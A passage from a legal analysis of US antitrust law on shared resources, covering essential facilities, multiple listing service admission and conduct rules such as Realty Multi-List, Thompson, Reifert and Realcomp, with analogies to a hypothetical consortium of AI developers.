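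This gives dominant firms an awkward incentive never to share a resource, because a firm that shares one for years and then stops faces more legal risk than a firm that never shared. Even so, an AI developer that acts alone to restrict its own model starts from a much stronger legal position than a group of developers that jointly restrict a shared one.

### Essential facilities

Some plaintiffs have tried to get around these limits with the essential facilities doctrine. Albeck's *Defining "Essential Facilities" after Trinko* describes it as the theory that a firm or consortium controlling a sufficiently important resource may have to share it with competitors. The usual test comes from a 1983 appeals court decision in a dispute between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it,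 that the monopolist has denied access, and that providing access is feasible.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the doctrine remains. The Supreme Court has never formally adopted it. In *Trinko*, the Court neither endorsed nor rejected it, but held that it could not apply because the 1996 statute already required Verizon to give access, as Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* explains. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a critical account, argues that the decision cast doubt on whether the doctrine survives. *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet* (Spulber and Yoo, 2007) called it unclear whether later courts would read *Trinko* as ending all antitrust claims to access.

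The main objection to the doctrine is that a company has less reason to build something valuable if its rivals can demand to use it. A judge who orders sharing may also have to set the price. Supporters respond that some facilities, such as the St. Louis terminals, cannot sensibly be built twice.

This dispute matters less to a consortium than to a single firm. The Court noted in *Trinko* that *Terminal Railroad* and *Associated Press* had involved joint action, which is more dangerous to competition and easier to remedy. When members already pay for access, a judge does not have to set a price and can order the group to admit the outsider on the same terms. The doctrine's decline therefore gives little protection to a consortium that excludes rivals.

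### Compass and Zillow

Compass encourages sellers to market a home in stages. It first shows the home privately, then advertises it as "coming soon", and finally enters it in the MLS. In 2025 Zillow announced it would refuse listings that brokers had marketed to consumers without making them widely available. Compass sued that June.

Compass accused Zillow of monopolising online home search, a single-firm claim, and of conspiring with others to boycott Compass's listings. Reuters' *US judge rejects Compass bid for injunction over Zillow online home listings* (2026) names the rival site Redfin as an alleged partner. Zillow's lawyers answered that a site may choose which listings it publishes, according to Real Estate News (2026).

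On 6 February 2026, after a four-day hearing, Judge Jeannette Vargas in New York declined to block the policy while the case continued. She found no direct evidence of an anticompetitive agreement between Zillow and Redfin. Compass therefore had to rely heavily on Zillow's own market power, for which the evidence was also weak. According to the order, as quoted in NAR's *Judge Rejects Compass Request to Block Zillow's Private Listing Rule*, even a market share of 50 to 66 percent would not have been enough without better evidence that Zillow could exclude competitors.

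The judge reasoned that buyers use several search sites at once "at little or no cost" (Marek, 2026, *Judge denies Compass request for 'Zillow ban' injunction*). Zillow's fame and network effects had not stopped buyers from trying its competitors, including new ones. *Compass loses bid to freeze 'Zillow ban'* (Courthouse News Service) adds that the recent arrival of competitors undermined Compass's argument.

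The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Vargas was deciding whether Compass was likely enough to win to justify an early order. There was no final judgment because Compass dropped the suit on 18 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Compass Drops Lawsuit Over Zillow's Home-Listing Rules* (2026) reported. The ruling still shows why it matters whether a firm acts alone. Had Compass proved that Zillow and Redfin agreed on the policy, it could have relied on Section 1, which does not require monopoly power. It would probably still have had to prove harm to competition, but two large sites acting together would have left buyers with fewer alternatives. When Zillow later lost access to a Chicago MLS's listings, it also alleged a group boycott, as Claims Journal's *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed* (2026) describes.

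### Questions for a consortium

A consortium that wants to attach conditions to access should first ask who decides whether a firm gets in and stays in. If the firm's direct competitors decide, the consortium resembles AP. Voting rules can obscure who has control. AP's members elected its directors, but members who held its bonds had extra votes, and 99 of the 1,247 members owned more than half of the bonds. The trial court found that the bondholders' votes controlled the outcome. An AI consortium could have staff or an outside panel decide individual cases by applying published criteria. This would make it harder for members to single out a competitor, though the criteria would still be an agreement among rivals if the members wrote them.

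The consortium also needs to know how much of the market depends on the resource, and counting members can be misleading. AP's members published about two-thirds of the daily newspapers but sold more than four-fifths of the copies. Similarly, five of fifty AI developers could account for most sales. Even then, the shared resource might give them little power if developers can easily use other resources alongside it, as home buyers use several search sites. But a broker in Alder has no such choice if all the other brokers put their listings in a single database.

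The last question is whether an excluded firm could build its own version. Suppose a comparable test suite would cost $5 million a year to run. A developer with $500 million in revenue could pay for it with 1 percent of that revenue, but a start-up with $10 million would need half. If start-ups are the firms keeping prices down, excluding them would also hurt customers.

Several excluded firms might share the cost of an alternative, unless the members of the existing venture have promised to support only that venture. The St. Louis railroads promised the terminal company all their river traffic, and the members of AP promised it their local news. An AI consortium would have a better defence if its members remained free to give the same data and tests to a competing project.

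## Rules on who may join

An admission rule can shut a firm out of a shared resource, however well the firm behaves. The main US precedent is *United States v. Realty Multi-List, Inc.* (1980), the first federal appeals court ruling on an MLS's membership criteria. The Fifth Circuit, which then covered Georgia and five other southern states, decided the case.

### A listing service in Columbus, Georgia

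Eight brokers in Columbus formed Realty Multi-List (RML) in 1967, each paying $200 for one share. By 1976 it had more than 45 member firms, over 4,300 listings and more than $50 million in sales that year. Members had to keep the listing book away from outsiders. The broker who listed a home could still work with a non-member to sell it, but other members could not answer a non-member's questions about the home.

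A competing listing service lost most of its active members to RML in the early 1970s, then revived after RML rejected Carter Realty, one of the city's largest brokerages. Witnesses said the service disbanded after RML members indicated that they would admit brokers who left it. RML admitted Carter and most of the other brokers in 1975, leaving RML as the only MLS in the county.

At first an applicant needed a state broker's licence, a recommendation from RML's membership committee and the votes of 85 percent of active members, who had no standards to guide them. The price of a share had reached $3,000 by 1973. That October the Justice Department warned RML that its rules might be illegal. RML dropped the vote and cut the price to $1,000, but the two sides could not agree on a settlement, and the department sued in August 1976. By then a licensed broker who agreed to follow RML's rules also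 had to

- keep an office in the county open during customary business hours,
- have a "favorable credit report and business reputation", and
- buy one share at whatever price RML's board set.

The department accepted the licence requirement but argued that RML could ask for nothing else except a fair share of its costs. A trial court ruled for RML without holding a trial, and the department appealed. RML had turned away only one person under the new criteria, so the appeal was about what the rules allowed RML to do.

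### Why the court refused the per se rule

The Fifth Circuit accepted that the rules amounted to a group boycott, because the members had agreed to pool their listings and withhold them from anyone who did not qualify. But it declined to condemn the rules per se, because a listing service clearly makes the housing market work better.

RML also needed some admission rules to function. It had to recover its costs. A broker who listed a home was legally responsible to the seller for what other members did when showing it, so brokers might refuse to share listings with people they had no reason to trust. Membership criteria could serve a useful purpose or simply keep out competitors, so the court needed to know more about RML's criteria before judging them, which meant using the rule of reason.

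### A test in stages

The court then set out a shortened form of the rule of reason, which a judge can apply to the wording of an admission rule.

1. **Market power.** The judge asks whether a broker without access can still compete effectively and on equal terms. The service need not be a monopoly. Relevant evidence includes how many brokers use it, the value of the homes listed on it, and whether those homes are more likely to sell than others. A successful service that most brokers use and that has no rival has enough power.
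2. **Competitive need.** If the service has that power, its rule must meet a legitimate need of the service itself.
3. **Fit.** The rule must be reasonably necessary to meet that need, and narrowly tailored to it.

A rule that fails the second or third stage is illegal as written. A challenger does not have to prove that the rule has already excluded a broker or raised commissions, because the court held that antitrust law forbids even the unused power to exclude without good reason. Nor does a court have to balance harms against benefits, since such a rule threatens competition and offers no benefit. A rule that passes can still fail under the full rule of reason, and a broker can also claim that the service applied a valid rule in a discriminatory way.

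This test would make Dunn's case in Alder much easier. Instead of proving substantial harm to competition, Dunn could show that brokers need the database and that the rule keeping Dunn out has no good justification. The Alder service also could not reply that Dunn was free to start its own database. The court considered that argument generally irrelevant once a service dominates, partly because a second database would split the listings again.

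A court today might ask for more than market power, since the Supreme Court's 2018 *American Express* decision also calls for some evidence that a restraint damages competition. Requiring narrow tailoring is also hard to reconcile with *Alston*, in which the Court said a business need not choose the least restrictive rule available.

### Protecting the public from bad brokers

RML defended its credit and reputation checks as a way to keep out dishonest or financially unsound brokers. The Fifth Circuit held that a general concern for professional standards could not justify exclusion from an MLS. It accepted the narrower reason that brokers need some protection from other members' misconduct before they will share their listings.

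Georgia already provided much of that protection. Applicants for a broker's licence had to show honesty and competence, complete real estate courses and pass a written exam. Brokers had to keep clients' money in a separate account that the state could inspect. A state commission investigated complaints and could suspend or revoke a licence. Courts in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey had held that an MLS may not add its own standards where a state regulates brokers this extensively.

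The Fifth Circuit did not go that far. It allowed an MLS to regulate the same matters as the state if the MLS could show either that it needed more protection than state law gave or that the state did not enforce its law. The MLS had the burden of proof because the court presumed that the state's rules were adequate and enforced.

RML replied that it needed to know whether an applicant was sound now, but Georgia renewed licences automatically every two years. The court answered that any member who discovered misconduct could report it to the state commission. Reporting would protect the public better than a private rejection, with less risk of wrongly excluding someone. In a footnote, the court suggested that RML might be able to refuse an applicant while charges were pending before the commission, but not once the commission had cleared the applicant.

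These criteria would have failed even if RML had proved a gap in state regulation, because they were too vague. RML had never defined a favourable credit report or business reputation, so it could have rejected a broker for paying bills slowly without defaulting, or for not being aggressive enough. One broker who had served on its board testified that he wanted an applicant to be "a fellow that I don't mind coming into my house". RML also bought credit bureau reports that covered applicants' marital status, drinking habits and neighbourhood.

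A vague rule like this is especially dangerous when competitors apply it. If the Alder service required a good reputation, nine brokers could decide that Dunn lacked one. They might sincerely believe it, because a firm that charges $500 for work they price in the thousands may well seem unprofessional to them.

RML claimed it was applying the criteria of the National Association of Realtors (NAR), which were much more precise. NAR defined a sound credit rating as having no pending bankruptcy and no financial problems likely to endanger people who dealt with the broker, and told its associations to ignore rumour. The court found no evidence that RML followed these definitions, but said they would have raised "a more difficult question". A rule addressing a similar concern might therefore have survived if it had been based on facts that someone could check.

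### Office hours and the price of a share

RML said its office-hours rule ensured that members would contribute listings and be available to negotiate. The court found the rule far broader than those aims required. A broker with another job could work evenings and weekends, when many clients were also free. RML could instead require every member to supply telephone numbers and could penalise any who neglected their listings.

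RML also said that it had never used the rule against part-time brokers and did not intend to. The court gave this little weight because the rule's wording allowed that use and some members thought part-time brokers should be kept out. According to the minutes of a 1976 board meeting, RML's lawyer had advised against a settlement partly because it would have let in a serviceman on full-time duty.

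The rule on shares failed because it set no limit on the price, so the board could exclude anyone by charging enough. The court relied on *Terminal Railroad*, the St. Louis case, in holding that RML had to offer membership for a fee based on its costs. The fee could include the cost of setting up a new member, a proportionate contribution to maintaining and developing the service, and reasonable reserves. RML could still sell shares to brokers who wanted to be owners and reserve some rights for them, such as a seat on the board.

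The government did not win outright. The court had only assumed that RML had enough market power, and it sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether RML did and whether its business affected interstate commerce.

### Having to join a Realtor association

RML was independent of any Realtor association, but many MLSs belong to one and have required their users to join it. *Judge Throws Out Realtor Membership Lawsuit in Win for NAR, MLSs* (Williams, 2026) reports that for decades NAR did not let affiliated MLSs admit non-members. A broker who joins usually has to belong and pay dues to a local, a state and the national association.

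Opponents call the membership rule illegal tying, because brokers have to buy association membership to get access to the database. One opponent persuaded the Eleventh Circuit in *Thompson v. Metropolitan Multi-List, Inc.* (1991). The case concerned Metro, an Atlanta listing service that was independent until the DeKalb Board of Realtors bought it and imposed the rule. The Eleventh Circuit has covered Georgia, Florida and Alabama since 1981 and inherited *Realty Multi-List* as precedent.

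Fletcher Thompson, a broker on the city's south side, did not want to become a Realtor, and Metro rejected him for that reason alone. His fellow plaintiff was the Empire Real Estate Board, a professional association founded in 1939, when the Realtors excluded African Americans. Like the Realtors, Empire had a code of ethics and arbitrated disputes. Some brokers could not afford to belong to both associations.

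To win a per se tying claim in that court, a plaintiff had to show that

- there were two separate products,
- buyers had to take the second to get the first,
- the seller had enough power over the first product to force the second on them,
- the arrangement affected a more than trivial amount of commerce in the second product, and
- the seller had an economic interest in sales of the second product.

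The court found enough evidence on all five for the claim to go to trial. Without a listing service, Thompson spent hours every day driving around and taking notes on homes for sale. Empire had tried a service without computers, which failed because it was too slow. An Empire officer said about 400 members and prospective members had left or decided not to join because of the cost of belonging to both associations. Empire charged each member $75 to $175 a year, so it was losing $30,000 to $70,000 annually.

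The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, ruled the other way on a similar requirement in *Reifert v. South Central Wisconsin MLS Corporation* (2006, available on FindLaw). Jay Reifert, a broker near Madison who represented only buyers, had belonged to the local Realtor association since 1988 and objected to paying dues of about $449 a year for services he did not want.

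The Seventh Circuit agreed that nobody could work as an estate agent in the area without the MLS. Reifert still lost because he had not shown that any other association competed with the Realtors for members. The court held that making people buy something they do not want does not harm competition if it takes no business from a rival seller.

| What the plaintiff had to show | Atlanta, *Thompson* | Madison, *Reifert* |
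|---|---|---|
| The MLS and association membership are separate products, and brokers must buy both | Enough evidence for trial | Yes |
| The MLS has enough market power | Enough evidence for trial | Yes |
| The rule takes business from rival associations | Enough evidence for trial: about 400 lost members | No: the court found no rivals |
| The MLS has an economic interest in association membership | Enough evidence for trial | Not decided |

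The court dismissed the twelve other organisations Reifert had named as serving only a niche, such as appraisers, buyers' agents or a particular ethnic community. Dismissing a group because it serves an ethnic community is hard to reconcile with *Thompson*, where most of Empire's members and their clients were African American. The concurring judge distinguished the two cases more convincingly, on the ground that Empire had evidence that it lost members because of the rule, while there was no evidence in Reifert's case that anyone had declined to join another group because of the Realtors' dues.

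The courts also considered different kinds of harm in the boycott claims. The Eleventh Circuit asked, as in *Realty Multi-List*, whether exclusion from the database hurt brokers and their customers, a question that does not depend on whether a rival association exists. Metro argued that brokers would not share listings without the Realtors' rules, which required Realtors to arbitrate their disputes and barred them from poaching one another's clients. The court accepted both aims but pointed out that Metro could impose these rules itself. The trial court was to find the membership requirement illegal if Metro proved to have market power, unless the Realtors offered a better justification.

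The Seventh Circuit instead required harm in the market for association membership, so Reifert's boycott claim failed along with his tying claim. It also noted that the MLS had not denied any licensed agent access for an anticompetitive reason. Reifert had access to the service throughout, unlike Thompson, whom Metro had excluded.

### Hardy and the recent suits

Garza (2026), in *MLS Membership Antitrust Fight Against NAR Heads to Sixth Circuit*, explains that NAR responded to *Thompson* by letting local MLSs and associations decide whether to require Realtor membership. She lists California, Alabama, Georgia and Florida as states where an MLS cannot require it. NAR's policy endorsed the requirement in principle until 2025, when NAR removed that language after an outside law firm assessed its legal risks.

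Elsewhere, brokers who challenge the requirement have mostly lost. In August 2024 Douglas Hardy and two other Michigan real estate professionals sued NAR, state and local associations, and Realcomp, the Michigan MLS that had lost before the FTC in 2009. They said the associations were forcing them to pay dues to access the database. Judge Jonathan Grey dismissed the case at the end of March 2026. Williams reports that the judge called some of their claims about the MLS "misleading and contradicted by reality", because people could find the listing information without joining the MLS. He also found the facts very different from those in *Thompson*. According to *NAR Ducks Another Membership Rules Antitrust Suit* (Perlman, 2026), he wrote that courts had been reaching the same result for more than 40 years.

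The plaintiffs' central argument on appeal, Garza reports, is that the earlier rulings Grey relied on came after both sides had gathered evidence, while he dismissed their case on the complaint alone. *Reifert* was one such ruling. Grey had called the adequacy of their market power claims "debatable" and acknowledged that the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, had never directly addressed the issue. The appeal was still pending on 9 September 2026.

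That day the Fifth Circuit, which had decided *Realty Multi-List*, upheld the dismissal of a similar suit by Lou Eytalis, a Texas broker who had disputed about $5,000 in association charges for inactive agents. *Broker Suing NAR Has Appeal Denied as MLS Access Lawsuits Sputter* (Williams, 2026) reports that the trial judge found she had described harm to herself but not to a market, and that the appeals court agreed her allegations were insufficient. She represented herself and the opinion was short, so the ruling probably does little to weaken *Realty Multi-List*. Together with *Reifert*, these cases suggest that brokers who object mainly to the dues are unlikely to win.

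### Notice, reasons and a hearing

RML did not check its information with applicants or tell them why it rejected them. The Fifth Circuit mentioned this only to explain why RML's procedures could not make up for its vague criteria. People who argue that antitrust law itself requires a fair procedure usually start with *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the exchange and relied on private telephone wires to firms that did. The exchange ordered those firms to disconnect him, without giving him notice, an explanation or a chance to respond. They could still trade with him by other means, but the Supreme Court held that the order was a group boycott because it took away a service he needed to compete.

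The exchange relied on a 1934 statute that gave it the job of policing its members. The Court agreed that the statute could protect some otherwise illegal restraints, but only as far as its purposes required. Refusing to tell an outsider what he had supposedly done, or to hear his answer, served none of those purposes. The Court therefore ruled against the exchange and did not need to decide whether the exchange had a good reason to cut Silver off.

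Later law narrowed *Silver*. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the buying cooperative case, antitrust law has required a fair procedure only of bodies that depend on a statute for protection.

Other bodies still have practical reasons to give notice and explain their decisions. Suppose the Alder service rejects Dunn without explanation and later tells a court that Dunn had entered false listings. The court may suspect that the real reason was Dunn's prices. A letter written at the time, naming the listings and inviting a reply, would make the service's account easier to believe. Dunn's reply might also show that the service had made a mistake. An appeal adds much less if the same competitors hear it, as at GIFCT.

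### What the government accepted in Atlanta

The Justice Department set out what it considered a lawful membership rule in a settlement with First Multiple Listing Service, which dominated northern Atlanta. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* explains the terms. When the department sued in October 1980, an applicant needed two years' experience as a broker in Georgia and the votes of at least 75 percent of active shareholders. Members could not use any other listing service.

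Applicants also had to have sold 240 homes within First Multiple's territory in the previous two years, or ten a month. A newcomer would have had to sell them without the database that local brokers considered essential.

Under the settlement, First Multiple had to admit any broker who

- held an active Georgia licence as a principal broker,
- did not face state proceedings that could lead to its suspension or loss,
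- agreed to follow the service's rules, as far as they were consistent with the settlement, and
- paid set-up costs, a reasonable security deposit and the same fees per use as everyone else.

The second condition closely resembles the Fifth Circuit's suggestion about pending charges. It lets the service act on doubts about a broker's honesty but leaves the state to decide whether those doubts are serious enough to pursue. If First Multiple questioned whether an applicant qualified, the settlement required it to explain the problem in writing and let the applicant present information in reply, but did not require a formal hearing.

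Much of the document deals with fees and payments, since a service that cannot reject applicants might try to price them out. Fees had to reflect reasonable expenses, and First Multiple had to return any surplus to its members. In the department's example, the service collects $750,000 and spends $600,000. Its shareholders may take about $51,000 as a return on their investment, and the remaining $99,000 or so goes back to the members. Any qualified broker could also buy a voting share for no more than $25,000, payable in instalments.

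First Multiple could no longer freeze admissions or stop members from using other services. It could bar its own officers and directors from holding similar posts at another service and require members to spend a reasonable number of unpaid hours helping to run it.

These terms show what the department would accept in 1980s Atlanta, but they do not mark the legal limit. First Multiple admitted no violation, and a service that had never been sued might be able to defend somewhat stricter criteria. The settlement did open the database, and in *Thompson* the Eleventh Circuit later described First Multiple as "an open service".

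### What separates accepted criteria from rejected ones

Courts have most readily accepted criteria that an outsider can check, such as a licence. In an earlier Michigan case against Realcomp, a court-appointed receiver wanted access to the MLS without a licence, which state law did not require him to hold. He sued after a local association refused him membership. Arent Fox's *Federal Court Dismisses Antitrust Challenge to Regional MLS Access Rules* reports that he lost, in part because he had not alleged that requiring a licence and membership fees was unreasonable.

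Some criteria cannot be fully objective, such as who plays golf well enough for a professional tour or which animals count as quarter horses. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged earlier cases on both, but it was stricter with RML because NAR's definitions showed that a listing service could be more precise. An AI consortium that admitted only "responsible" developers would have the same problem as RML, a criterion vaguer than it needs to be. It would be in a stronger position if it named the tests a developer must run and the evidence it would accept, even if experts still had to judge the results.

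A membership criterion also needs a purpose connected to the shared resource. A market building has limited stalls and a golf tournament has limited places, so each may have to turn people away. A listing database has no such limit and becomes more useful as more brokers join. An AI consortium could therefore defend a membership cap more easily for a laboratory with scarce staff and computers than for a database of incident reports.

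Confidentiality is another legitimate purpose, but it does not justify excluding a whole class of firms on a guess that they will leak. The trial court in RML's case had feared that part-time brokers would sell or give away the listings. The Fifth Circuit saw no reason to think they were more likely to do so than anyone else, and RML already had a rule against disclosure. A consortium that denied small developers access to its test questions for fear of leaks would need evidence that small firms leak more. It could ask every member to sign the same confidentiality agreement and expel any that broke it.

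First Multiple's sales requirement was also circular, because brokers needed the database to make the sales that would qualify them to use it. An AI consortium would create a similar problem if it admitted only companies that had already released a frontier model, and new companies needed its tests to release one safely.

In several of these disputes, the body could have achieved its aim with a rule for members instead of a barrier to joining. RML could have penalised brokers who neglected their listings, and Metro could have written its own arbitration rule. Such rules let a new competitor join and give it a chance to comply.

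## Rules on how members compete

A listing service may admit a broker but still have rules that favour a different way of doing business. Realcomp, a Michigan service, admitted discount brokers and charged them the same fees as everyone else, but kept many of their listings off the websites where buyers looked for homes. The FTC ruled against it in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2011. Home sellers later won a much larger case against NAR in a Missouri court, which treated a rule on how brokers were paid as price fixing.

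### Two ways to pay a broker

Most Realcomp brokers worked under exclusive right to sell agreements, which the FTC called full-service listings. Under these agreements, the seller owes the listing broker a commission, typically six percent of the price, no matter who finds the buyer. The listing broker usually handles the whole sale and gives half the commission to the cooperating broker, or keeps all of it if the buyer has no broker.

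Under an exclusive agency agreement, the seller also hires one listing broker but owes that broker nothing more if the seller finds the buyer. The seller pays an upfront fee, often $500, and chooses which services to buy. A cooperating broker who brings a buyer still receives about three percent. Dunn, the $500 broker in Alder, works roughly this way.

Kovacic describes how Craig Mincy, a Michigan broker, advertised the difference on a $300,000 home:

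| Who brings the buyer | Seller pays under a full-service listing | Seller pays under Mincy's exclusive agency listing |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperating broker | $18,000 | $9,495 |
| Nobody: the buyer has no broker | $18,000 | $495 |

The internet made the case in the second row more common, because buyers could search for homes themselves. It also worried traditional brokers, whose customers had begun to ask for lower commissions.

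### How Realcomp hid the cheaper listings

Realcomp adopted its website policy in 2001, as discount brokers were entering its area. The policy kept exclusive agency listings out of the data that Realcomp sent to Realtor.com, its own site MoveInMichigan.com, and member brokers' sites. Realcomp began actively enforcing the policy in 2004, when it also started requiring members to state the type of every listing.

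A second policy, from 2003, left exclusive agency listings out of brokers' default searches of the database. Brokers who wanted to see them had to change the settings. Members heard about this only in a training class when they joined. Mincy had not known about it while he was a full-service broker. After he switched to discount listings, about six brokers a week phoned him because they could not find his homes in the database.

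Discount brokers might have escaped both policies by charging a flat fee under an exclusive right to sell agreement. Realcomp made that harder in 2004 with a minimum service rule. A listing counted as full-service only if the broker performed five tasks, including arranging viewings, presenting offers and negotiating for the seller.

Realcomp dropped the search default and the minimum service rule in 2007, after the FTC had filed its complaint, but it defended the website policy throughout the case. In keeping that policy, Realcomp was also defying NAR, which had told its affiliated services in November 2006 to include exclusive agency listings in their website data. NAR still helped pay for Realcomp's legal defence.

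### How much exposure discount brokers lost

Realcomp did not dispute that it had substantial market power. It was the largest MLS in Michigan, almost half of the state's Realtors belonged to it, and it had a large share of listings in each of its four counties. The parties disagreed about how much harm the policies could do when discount brokers still had access to the database.

The FTC's administrative law judge thought the harm was slight and dismissed the complaint in 2007. The database alone reached about 80 percent of buyers, and a discount broker could reach about 90 percent by also entering a home in a second MLS that sent its listings to Realtor.com. In *Realcomp II, Ltd. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Moore, 2011), the Sixth Circuit replied that losing access to a tenth of buyers could well be an unreasonable restraint.

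Using a second MLS also cost money. Mincy's company spent about two working weeks a year keeping its listings there up to date. Even then, the duplicate listings did not appear on MoveInMichigan.com or on most member brokers' sites.

Realcomp's own data showed a gap inside the database as well. Between January 2004 and October 2006, members viewed the average full-service listing 5.1 times a day and the average exclusive agency listing 3.2 times. In 2006 they emailed full-service listings 6.9 times for each day on the market and exclusive agency listings 1.9 times. Brokers might have avoided the cheaper listings whatever the default was, so these figures do not prove that the default caused the gap. But an industry expert testified that he had never heard of brokers doing this, and the phone calls to Mincy suggest that many brokers did not know what the search had left out.

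### The economists' dispute

The FTC's economist, Darrell Williams, looked at exclusive agency listings as a share of all listings in an MLS. He compared that share at Realcomp before and after all its policies were in force, and between areas with and without similar restrictions.

| Comparison | Share without the restrictions | Share with them |
|---|---|---|
| Realcomp, May 2004 and October 2006 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
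| Boulder, Colorado, before and after it adopted restrictions | 2.03% | 0.98% |
| Average of six unrestricted areas and three restricted ones | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Dayton, Ohio, and Realcomp, 2002 to 2006 | 1.24% | 1.01% |

The share of discount listings at Realcomp fell by less than one percentage point, which the administrative law judge considered insignificant. Kovacic, writing for the full commission, replied that discount listings had lost half of their small share, and that the effect on a newcomer will always look small when measured against the whole market. The effect on a seller could be large. Moore estimated that an exclusive agency listing would save about $6,000 on a $200,000 home.

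It was harder to show that the policies had caused the drop at Realcomp, and the timing alone is weak evidence. Nationally, limited-service brokers' market share rose from 2 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2005, then fell to 8 percent in 2006. The administrative law judge blamed the fall on a weak housing market, in which sellers wanted more professional help. Some witnesses said that a weak market makes cheap listings more attractive, and Kovacic pointed out that NAR had allowed other listing services to impose the same restrictions until late 2006.

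The comparison between areas is stronger, but Dayton was a problem for the FTC. It was statistically the most similar to Detroit of the six unrestricted areas, yet its share was barely above Realcomp's. Shares in the six ranged from 1.24 percent in Dayton to 14 percent, so something other than listing rules also mattered. Moore acknowledged that a larger sample would have strengthened the study, but noted that Dayton's share was still 22.7 percent higher than Realcomp's.

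Williams tried to separate the causes with regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He found that Realcomp's policies were associated with a discount share 5.47 to 6.15 percentage points lower. Realcomp's economist, David Eisenstadt, said Williams had left out relevant factors. When Eisenstadt added metropolitan-area measures of certain factors, such as household income, to the local ones, he could no longer distinguish the policies' effect from zero.

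Williams replied that the two sets of measures largely repeated each other. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of factors that rise and fall together, so adding near-duplicates makes its estimates less precise and can hide a real effect. He added Eisenstadt's factors at the local level only and still found a reduction of 5.2 points. Eisenstadt admitted that the two sets were highly correlated. Moore allowed that metropolitan figures might add some information but accepted the FTC's reasons for leaving them out.

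The size of Williams's estimate is hard to believe. Realcomp's discount share was about 1 percent, so the regressions imply that it would have been 6 or 7 percent without the policies. But it was only 1.5 percent before all the policies were in force. A much higher share was possible, since discount brokers were growing quickly elsewhere, but the evidence that the policies hurt them is stronger than the evidence of how much. Williams also did not separate the effect of the website policy from the effects of the other two.

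Moore did not have to decide which economist was right, because an appeals court must accept the FTC's factual findings if a reasonable person could reach them on the evidence. She held that the findings met this standard. She also held that the FTC could rely on Realcomp's market power and the nature of the website policy even if the proof of actual harm was inconclusive. Realcomp then had to justify the policy.

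The FTC had also condemned the policies under a shorter test, which does not require proof of market power when a restraint is obviously suspicious. Moore did not decide whether that test applied. She noted that most earlier MLS cases concerned brokers whom a service had shut out completely, as in *Realty Multi-List*, while Realcomp's policy was an internal rule on how it distributed listings.

### Why the free-riding defence failed

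Realcomp's main defence was that exclusive agency sellers were free-riding, or benefiting from something that others pay for. Free-riding is a serious concern in antitrust law, and a restriction that prevents it can help competition. For example, if one shop pays for a showroom and trained staff, customers may get advice there and then buy from a cheaper shop that has neither. The first shop might then close its showroom, and customers would lose the advice.

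Realcomp argued that its members paid for the service while exclusive agency sellers used it to find buyers without paying a cooperating broker. The administrative law judge agreed, but Kovacic and Moore both rejected the argument because nobody was getting anything free. An exclusive agency seller could list a home in the database only through a broker who belonged to Realcomp, and that broker paid the same dues as other members but got less for them. Discount brokers also helped pay for MoveInMichigan.com, which would not show their exclusive agency listings.

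Cooperating brokers were also paid for their work. They received the same three percent for bringing a buyer under both kinds of agreement, and they brought the buyer in about 80 percent of exclusive agency sales. In the remaining sales, they had provided no service to pay for. A full-service listing broker also had a reason to look for a buyer who had no broker, to keep the whole six percent, and Realcomp had no rule against that. Kovacic wrote that the traditional brokers who lost business to cheaper listings were "losing money through competition".

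Realcomp also argued that exclusive agency listings put buyers with brokers at a disadvantage. Suppose a buyer with a broker offers $300,000 for a home, and a buyer without one offers $295,000. Under an exclusive agency agreement, the seller pays the first buyer's broker $9,000 and keeps $291,000, so the lower offer is worth more. Under a full-service agreement, the seller pays a six percent commission either way, so the higher offer is worth more to the seller.

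Kovacic accepted that this could happen but considered it ordinary competition, in which a buyer who costs less to deal with has an advantage. Preventing it would only protect commissions. A rule that protects members from a cheaper way of selling needs some other benefit to justify it, and Realcomp could not show one.

Realcomp also could not show that these concerns had led it to adopt the policies. The board's resolutions did not mention the concerns, and Realcomp raised them only after the FTC filed its complaint. None of the governors who testified could explain why the board had adopted the website policy or the search default.

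### Rules rewritten to treat members alike

Most listing services that faced similar complaints settled. Between 2006 and 2009 the FTC obtained consent orders, which are binding settlements, from services in places such as Austin, Williamsburg, northern Colorado, north-east Wisconsin and Pittsburgh. These services had kept exclusive agency listings off public websites or otherwise treated them worse than full-service ones. The orders barred them from discriminating against a listing because of its contract type.

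According to Kovacic, the order against Realcomp was consistent with those settlements. It barred Realcomp for ten years from treating exclusive agency and other non-traditional listings worse than traditional ones, but let it charge dues and require members to participate in the service. The FTC did not set commissions or tell brokers which services to offer, and sellers could still choose a full-service broker.

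The Justice Department brought a similar case against NAR in 2005. Some brokers had begun to serve customers mainly through password-protected websites, where registered customers could search the MLS listings. This saved the brokers time, and some passed on part of the saving through lower commissions or rebates. NAR's policy let traditional brokers withhold their listings from these sites, even though the online brokers could have given customers the same listings in person.

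NAR settled in 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. The court's decree, which applied for ten years, required NAR to let online brokers show their customers the listings that other brokers could provide by hand, post or email. A seller could still keep a home off the internet, but a competing broker could no longer keep a whole set of listings off it.

The listing service in Columbia, South Carolina, also agreed to give up its contested rules, including the one that made brokers negotiate for every seller and attend every closing. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2025), filed in a later commission case, lists the August 2009 final judgment in the suit over those rules.

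### Paying the buyer's broker

NAR adopted another rule in 1996 that affected almost every member. According to *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors* (2022), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, a listing broker could not list a home on an MLS without including an offer of payment to any broker who brought the buyer. The rule did not set an amount, but NAR's code of ethics allowed brokers to negotiate it only before the buyer's broker showed the home. The payment did not depend on how many hours the buyer's broker worked.

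Missouri home sellers sued NAR and several large brokerages in 2019, arguing that the rule kept commissions high. Suppose an Alder seller has offered three percent to whichever broker brings a buyer, and one buyer's broker would do the work for one percent. That broker has no reason to ask for less than three. The buyer has little reason to look for a cheaper broker, because the seller pays and the service seems free. A seller who offers only one percent may worry that brokers will take their clients to other homes.

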